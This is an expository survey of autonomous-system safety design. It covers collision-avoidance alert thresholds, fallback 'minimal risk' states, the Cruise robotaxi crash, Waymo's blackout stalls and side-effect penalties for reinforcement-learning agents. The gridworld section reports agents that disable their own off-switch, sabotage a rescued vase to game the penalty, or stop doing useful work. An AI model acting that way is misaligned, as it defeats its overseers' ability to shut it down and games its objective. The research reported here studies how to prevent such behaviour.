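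The figures support this order. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Making the system more sensitive could therefore prevent at most another 2% of these crashes. If the extra false alarms led pilots to switch it off on one flight in ten, it would prevent only about 88%.

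Engineers also need a test for whether an intervention came too early. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires at least one control input to reach its maximum before the aircraft is closest to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the pilot still had time to act and the system should have waited. By the last moment, an alert pilot would normally have begun to pull up, so no response is strong evidence that something is wrong.

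Auto GCAS can wait because the ground does not move and the aircraft performs the recovery itself, whereas ACAS X usually has to allow for a slow pilot and another aircraft that may turn or climb. But waiting leaves little room for error. If a jet losing 100 metres of height a second takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g, it will lose roughly another 230 metres. If its terrain map shows the ground 50 metres too low and the system has left no margin for this, the jet will hit the ground during the recovery.

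Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 crashes of this kind by US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, gives a probably more recent count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

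Both counts come from organisations with an interest in the system's success, but they are easier to believe because the system intervenes late, which leaves less doubt about what would have happened otherwise. *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) describes a student who passed out during a turn of up to 8.4 g and whose aircraft was in a steep dive when the system recovered it.

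### Who decides what a false alarm costs

Experiments can measure how many needless alerts and near collisions a design produces, but they can't establish how many needless alerts are as bad as one near collision, so someone has to make that judgment. The two kinds of error may also endanger different people. A car that brakes for a shadow endangers the people in the car behind, while failing to brake for a pedestrian endangers the pedestrian.

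ACAS X's developers treated the penalties partly as settings they could adjust until the system behaved acceptably. Their first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS, including ten times in 21 seconds in one encounter. They raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, to rule out behaviour that would have confused pilots. Taken literally, an infinite penalty makes a second reversal worse than a collision, which nobody believes. After nine versions and 15 months, ACAS X reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

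This approach lets people judge results instead of abstract penalties. A pilot may not know what number to assign to a reversal but can easily say that ten in one encounter is too many. The developers also required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Meeting that requirement would have avoided the need to weigh one measure against another, but ACAS X fell short, so somebody had to decide that 60% fewer advisories was worth a lower alert rate in very close encounters.

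Auto GCAS ranks its aims instead of assigning them weights, but its designers still have to judge what counts as interference. If avoiding interference came strictly before preventing crashes, the system could never act, because any intervention might be needless. Defining interference more narrowly, so that fewer interventions count, allows earlier recoveries but also more false alarms.

Designers can also ask the people affected. Katz and colleagues describe preference elicitation, which infers the weights from people's choices between possible designs. If someone is indifferent between one extra near collision and 1,000 extra alerts, a near collision should get 1,000 times the weight of an alert. Katz and colleagues name aviation authorities, manufacturers and pilots' associations, but not passengers, who have to rely on the authorities to represent them.

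People can disagree about how much harm needless braking does and still agree on whether to brake. If there is a 5% chance that someone is in the road, the car should brake as long as needless braking does less than about 4.7 units of harm, so people who estimate that harm at 1 unit and at 4 units would both have the car brake. Estimates of 1 and 10 units lead to different decisions, but only while the probability is between 1.1% and 10%, and another observation may move it out of that range.

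## When stopping is not safe

A car that brakes for a shadow can usually drive on a few seconds later. The choice is harder when a system cannot continue its task and needs a fallback state. Designers often choose a standstill, but many autonomous systems have no state that is safe everywhere.

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. Suppose a driver behind it is travelling at 30 metres per second and notices it from 100 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, she will hit it at about 41 kilometres per hour. If the car had continued at 15 metres per second, she would have matched its speed after closing only about 39 metres of the gap.

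Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that severe weather blows out to sea, where it loses contact with its base station. Landing on the water may not be appropriate, and hovering until the signal returns uses up the battery. Suppose the drone has six minutes of power left, is 1 kilometre from shore, and flies at 15 metres per second into a headwind of 10 metres per second, so it needs 200 seconds to reach the shore. If it first hovers for three minutes, it will come down 100 metres from the shore.

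A ship that stops its engines in a narrow channel may drift aground or block the channel, because its rudder works only while water flows past it.

### What "minimal risk" means

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the minimal risk condition in its recommended practice J3016. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the computer engineer Philip Koopman (2024) explains that this is only a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

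UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses the related term "minimum risk manoeuvre". In the original version, in force since 2021, a car slows down and stops in its own lane if its driver does not respond to a request to take over.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to J3016's definition of "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at automation level 3 instead of level 4. He also reports that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would be more accurate but would not set a minimum standard.

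### Choosing a strategy outside the domain

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to define a minimum risk strategy, which determines how a system responds when it leaves its operational design domain. Often the safest response is to return to that domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep should rise, and a ship may be able to choose a route with wider channels, but a car in extreme weather may be unable to return.

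The strategy can also be a set of behaviours. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. An underwater robot needs similar behaviours, but it must also avoid endangering other vessels while it waits.

Handing control to a person is another option, but people are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods, and they lose skills they seldom use. The system is also most likely to hand over control in difficult or unusual situations. An operator who misunderstands what the system is doing may override a safe action with a dangerous one.

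Hawkins and colleagues accept that continuing autonomously may be the safest option if nobody can take over. For example, fog might close in on a motorway while nobody in the car is able to drive. Suppose 20 vehicles a minute approach in the car's lane, and 1 driver in 10,000 would fail to avoid a stationary car. If the car stops and recovery takes half an hour, it has about a 6% chance of being hit. Driving slowly to the next exit is better if the chance of a crash on the way is 1%.

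Nobody has shown how well the car drives outside its domain, so the 1% is little more than a guess. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect a system to spend only a limited time there. They are less careful in their table of transitions, where they rate ending autonomous operation outside the domain as something that "should be safe", without requiring that anyone has taken control.

They also want developers to record which risks each group is prepared to accept, because the engineers who judge whether a risk is acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it. For a car, the groups they name are its occupants and other road users. A car that blocks a street can also harm someone at home waiting for an ambulance.

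### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise (2024) filed two reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the other, by the engineering firm Exponent, covers the technical causes. Cruise commissioned both, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the most favourable picture possible.

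The empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, a pedestrian walked against her signal onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
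|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 kilometres per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 kilometres per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
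| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour. According to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 30 metres if the wheel problem had not stopped it.

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Koopman cites a calculation later in the same report, which found that braking immediately when she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At its speed, the car would have needed about 4.2 metres to stop if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, so the brakes would have had to take hold within about 0.3 seconds. A machine could do that, but it would have very little time to recognise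 the danger.

### The belief that was wrong

The software correctly detected a collision but wrongly identified it as a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane.

The software located an impact using its last track of the object. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the LiDAR sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the resulting track put her beside the car. The relevant error was her position. Better classification would not have helped, because the software responded to a collision with anything other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian.

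A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move to pull over, but its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not classify the spot as suitable for stopping. If either error had not occurred, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Koopman argues that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. The software had lost track of a pedestrian just before a collision, which should have been reason enough to stay still. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before continuing.

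The car could also have waited for help. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and later described seeing and hearing bumps, but the car had begun moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Waiting a minute is worthwhile whenever the probability that someone is under the car is above 0.1%, if moving off with someone there would do 1,000 times as much harm as the wait and the assistants can reliably tell whether anyone is there. A car that has just hit something it cannot locate should assume a much higher probability.

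Cruise had a reason to clear the lane quickly, because the city had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design. But when emergency crews arrived, they asked Cruise to keep the car where it was until they had freed the pedestrian.

### How the regulators responded

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives met several agencies that day and tried to play a full video of the crash, but Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. In most of the meetings, the representatives did not bring up the dragging. Cruise's first written report to the federal road-safety regulator also left it out.

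On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. It accused the company of failing to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre, which had increased the risk of further injury. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The Utilities Commission ordered the company to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete and misleading information. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations. Koopman considers the lack of disclosure, more than the crash, arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down operations.

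### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Two years later, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake and stayed still for too long. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer.

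It is reasonable for a self-driving car to request confirmation that a traffic signal is dark when dark signals are rare. Suppose 1 signal in 1,000 is dark, and the car's software recognises 99% of dark signals but also reports 0.1% of working ones as dark. Only about half of its reports of a dark signal would be correct, and a car that acted on a wrong one might drive through a red light. In a district where 90% of the signals have lost power, more than 99.9% of such reports would be correct. A car without information about the power cut will still request confirmation it no longer needs.

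According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the Utilities Commission, its cars encountered the first dark signals around noon and had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

Waits can grow long even when requests only modestly exceed what the assistants can handle. Suppose the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 8. If the number rises to 14, the backlog grows by 4 a minute, so after half an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 12 minutes. Once requests fall back to 8 a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog. Smith suggests that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make these delays worse.

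Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

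### What the stationary cars blocked

Before Waymo released these figures, its representative had told the Commission that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's account gives a better idea of the consequences. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), officials list three cases that affected the fire department:

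- At the substation fire, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another car blocked a crew on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher who had called Waymo to get it moved was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to keep their cars out of the area.

Waymo cars also blocked public transport in at least seven cases, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. They had also had trouble getting an effective response from the hotline in June 2025, before the power cut.

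The city identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Officials believe the true number was higher, because staff prioritized emergencies over paperwork. They also acknowledge that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that prevents new trips but does not remove the cars from the road.

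### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a district as having lost power, so that cars there are prepared for dark signals and send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert, which should let Waymo respond sooner. According to SFCTA, Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

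These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but they probably won't help with a different emergency. If an earthquake damages roads, a car that has data about the power cut may still need help at every blocked street. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot judge how large a surge in requests for help the company could handle.

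In The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, Koopman calls the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars, and argues that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. An earlier suspension would have helped, but having the cars wait for an answer, however long it took, was also a design decision. It made the fleet depend on how many people were available to respond.

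### One stopped car and a whole fleet

If one car stops at a junction, other drivers can usually go around it and a remote assistant can attend to it immediately, but hundreds of stopped cars may block the road and have to wait for help.

Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. If they need it independently, about 8 will be waiting on average, and 20 assistants will almost always be enough. If a power cut raises the chance to 20%, about 166 cars will need help at once. Safety analysts who examined one car at a time could approve the stopping rule without discovering this surge, because it happens when many cars stop for the same reason.

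The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped cars. If an ambulance has three possible routes and each independently has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stopped car, the chance that all three are blocked is one in a million. If each has a 30% chance, it is 2.7%. Stopped cars can trap one another, as Smith noticed in images from San Francisco. Clearing them may then require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car separately.

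A fleet can also stop because of an internal fault. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, with minor collisions but no injuries. Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Based on the earlier motorway figures, a car stopped in a lane for two hours would have a 21% chance of being hit.

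In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger said that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road, with lorries speeding past on both sides, and that its emergency call system was useless. The doors could be opened, but that is little help to a passenger who would have to step into fast traffic. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police were still treating the event as a system failure the next day, without a detailed cause.

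A stopped car may not stay in a stable condition. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood for so long that their batteries ran out. Tow trucks had to remove several. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that during the November floods, one Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk and forced other drivers to go around it. Stopping was better than driving into deep water, as the car in San Antonio had done, but it still left an obstacle in the road.

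### The case for a simple stopping rule

Engineers can verify a rule to brake and stay put more easily than a rule to find a better place to stop. Stopping in a straight line mainly requires working brakes, and engineers can test it across a range of speeds and road surfaces. Pulling over also requires an accurate map, detection of free space, predictions of other traffic and working steering. The car may be stopping because one of these has failed. If each of the four independently works 95% of the time after a fault, all four will work only about 81% of the time.

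The Cruise crash strongly supports a simple rule that a car should stay still after any collision until a person has checked. The software correctly detected that the car had hit something, but then chose the wrong one of two responses. Under this rule, the car would not have dragged the pedestrian.

The argument against the rule is that testing whether a car can stop does not show that it is safe where it stops. The verified fallback paths described earlier prevent a car from causing a collision, but they do not guarantee that an ambulance can get past it afterwards. Other people then have to deal with the car, and Smith argues that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco are effectively subsidising driverless cars by doing this work. A simple rule is also especially likely to make every car in a fleet stop for the same reason at the same time.

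A reasonable compromise is to make the rule depend on why the car needs to stop. After a collision, it should stay still until someone has established that it can move safely. If it is only unsure how to proceed and its sensors and brakes still work, it should try to leave the traffic lane before waiting for help. This would require more verification, but developers could limit the work by choosing and checking suitable stopping places in advance.

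A single car's rules cannot detect that hundreds of other cars have stopped, so the company also has to monitor the whole fleet. In SFMTA's comments, San Francisco asks regulators to require emergency plans that expand with the number of cars, and to have companies test those plans in exercises with the city. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's stricter demand that companies prove they could handle an earthquake. An exercise could show how many cars a company can move in an hour when its usual communications are down, though it cannot prove that the company could handle an earthquake.

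## What the harm of an action is measured against

The harm of an action is measured against a baseline, which is an alternative course of events. When San Francisco's officials report that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, their baseline is the same events without the car. If their baseline were a street that the power cut had already jammed, they might attribute a much shorter delay to the car.

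A system that only has to choose between options can often do without a baseline. The threshold for braking, for example, depends on the difference between the harm of braking and the harm of driving on, and measuring both against the same baseline would not change that difference. Designers need a baseline if they want a system to treat harm it causes as worse than harm it fails to prevent. They also need one if they cannot list the possible harms in advance and instead penalise the system for side effects, which are changes its task did not call for. SABENCH could compare an office agent's changes with a list of what the user had authorised, but nobody could write a complete list for a robot that tidies a house.

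### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent that earns its reward only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands in its way. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward $r$ at every step:

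$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ is from the baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent will walk around the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large and there is no other way to make one.

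| Baseline | Changes it blames on the system | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Every change since the system began, whoever or whatever caused it | To prevent changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction (the system never acted) | Every difference from a world in which it did nothing, for as long as the difference lasts | To undo the good its task achieved |
| Stepwise inaction (the system did not act at this step) | The effects of its latest action, once | To ignore harm that doing nothing would also have caused |

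Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal nearby. If the customer eats the sushi, that is an irreversible change from the starting state. When the starting state was the baseline, agents using either of the two better measures of change described below took the dish off the belt to prevent this.

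In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The inaction baseline is a world in which the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a difference at every later step. If the penalty is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase safe loses 30 points. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight versions of the penalty, and with five of them the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

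In these two tests, a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. Agents scored 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unwanted behaviour. Those without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, while the penalised agents that interfered with the sushi or put the vase back scored 0.

With the stepwise baseline, every version passed both tests. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, at the step when it also earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Comparing only the next moment would miss harm that comes later, so the method also simulates what would follow if the agent then did nothing. But sometimes an agent should undo an effect, as when a robot opens a fire door to get through and should close it again. Under the inaction baseline, the robot has a reason to close the door, because it would have stayed shut if the robot had done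 nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door becomes part of the baseline a moment later, so leaving it open adds no further penalty.

### Relative reachability

The penalty also needs a measure of how far the present state is from the baseline. The simplest one depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. By this measure, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred, since neither is reversible.

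A third gridworld shows the consequence. A box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can either push it to the right, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route that wedges it in a corner permanently. Neither push is exactly reversible, because even if the agent moves the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and wedges the box in the corner.

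Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. $R(x;s)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $s$ and 0 if it can never get there from $x$. In between, it can fall with distance, for example by 1% a step, so that a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The penalty is the average loss over the set $S$ of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

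Suppose all 100 states are reachable from the baseline, and the measure ignores how far away they are. If pushing the box to the right leaves 90 states reachable and wedging it leaves 40, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6 respectively. Agents using this measure took the safe route almost every time, whichever baseline they used.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure a change by how it affects what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its real one. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward it could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. (In the ACAS X table $Q$ was a cost, but here a high value is good.) The penalty compares each action with doing nothing,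 written $\varnothing$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a factory robot could score 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, but 10, 3 and 2 after breaking a machine. The changes add up to 5, a quarter of the 20 points it could score by doing nothing. Multiplying that quarter by $\lambda$, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67 by default, gives a penalty of about 0.17 points for breaking the machine.

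The auxiliary goals can be random. An action with a large effect usually makes many goals easier or harder to achieve, so it will probably also affect what the designer wanted but failed to specify. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals, and found that five were enough in their tests.

Several designs were compared in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

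| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

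The off-switch example shows why AUP penalises gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, it will be off within two steps and unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would want.

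Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains too, so the results are better evidence for those two choices than for using random goals. The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its gridworld and planned nine steps ahead, while a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. A penalty weight $\lambda$ above 1 also stops the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the run and makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, which brings the fraction in the formula to 1. The agent's reward for finishing is then $1 - \lambda$, which is negative.

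### When doing nothing means a crash

In the gridworlds, an agent that does nothing stays where it is, but a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing, and that already includes the crash.

AUP can also penalise the car for staying on the road. Suppose one turn of the wheel is enough to avoid a barrier, and the auxiliary values add up to 100 if the car turns and 10 if it does nothing and crashes. The change is 90, which the formula divides by the do-nothing total of 10. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the penalty for turning is about 6 points, and doing nothing has no penalty. In the gridworlds, completing the task earned 1 point. A designer could scale the penalty differently, but steering would still count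 as a large side effect.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but warn that it is hard to define one independently of the task. It would have to specify the car's lane and speed, what it does at a junction, and when it gives way. The rule for giving way matters most, because a baseline car that keeps its lane and speed whatever is ahead will hit anyone standing in the road. A real car that hits the same person will then count as having caused no harm relative to the baseline.

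A definition like this works only for driving, whereas a penalty for side effects was appealing because nobody had to describe each environment separately. A car with an online verification layer could use its fallback path as the baseline instead, but that path usually ends in a standstill, which is not always safe. Another possible baseline is a human driver. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy (2021) proposed measuring an agent against one that always delegates to a person, but many driverless cars have nobody on board who is ready to drive.

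An insulin pump raises a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as whatever has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If switching off the pump's software leaves the infusion running at its last rate, the patient in the baseline case keeps receiving insulin. If switching it off stops the infusion, that patient receives none, and almost anything the pump does will look like an improvement.

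### Attempts to use the methods on larger systems

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states. A grid of 25 squares with an agent and three boxes has up to about 390,000 arrangements, or about 150 billion pairs. AUP scales better because it learns one set of values for each auxiliary goal, but those values are still hard to learn in a large environment.

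*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models, and raises or lowers the penalty's weight according to how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati report that this substantially reduced ethical violations in a set of games while preserving the agent's reward. Their guarantee depends on the baseline action being safe, because a large enough penalty makes the agent choose that action every time. This condition usually holds when the baseline is leaving a program unedited, but it fails when the baseline is letting go of a steering wheel.

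The stepwise baseline is also still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before it acts, and penalises only the harmful consequences.

A penalty cannot replace the task reward. In experiments for *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty alone learned to avoid it by doing nothing useful, and their success rate fell to zero in every run. One would expect this if the baseline is doing nothing, because inaction is then the only choice that is never penalized.

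### Harm compared with a default action

Penalties for side effects measure change to the surroundings, which may or may not hurt anyone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm to a person by asking how much better off she would have been if the system had taken a default action $\bar{a}$ instead. If the system took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is:

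$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} \Pr(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

$U$ is the value of an outcome to the person, and $y^*$ stands for each outcome the default action might have produced. The maximum leaves out cases where the default would have been worse for her. Those cases count as benefit, which has a similar formula.

In the paper's main example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate, but they differ in which patients die.

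| Of 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 500 | 400 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 200 | 100 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 100 |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so each raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%, and a system that only maximised survival would rank them equally.

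To make a system avoid causing harm, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the value of the outcome. Any weight above zero favours treatment 1. With a weight of 1, treatment 2 would have to save about 87% of patients to be as good as treatment 1. The designer has to decide how many additional deaths from the disease are acceptable to avoid one death from the drug.

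A trial cannot establish the harm of 0.1 directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment. If only patients who would have died untreated had the allergy, the harm would be 0, and if only patients who would have recovered untreated had it, the harm would be 0.2. The survival rates would be the same in all three cases, so the calculation needs a causal model as well as the trial's results.

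Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system choose an action even though a less harmful one would be at least as good for the person. This is true even if the system can retrain after the change. The proof does not show that such changes are common.

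Expected harm can sometimes be greatly reduced with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, taking a dose of zero as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a slightly lower one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the expected improvement in symptoms by only 2%. These figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has tested the doses on patients for this purpose.

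### Harm compared with a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person affected could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for her than this level and taking the action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The first condition separates harming from failing to benefit. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect any, so his situation is no worse than the default and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and Batman had bought him new clubs every season for years, the default might include them, and keeping them would then count as harm. Similarly, a customer who leaves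 no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

For the second condition, Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. But if one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so it harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict in cases like this by measuring only the direct effect of an event. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst choose which effects to count.

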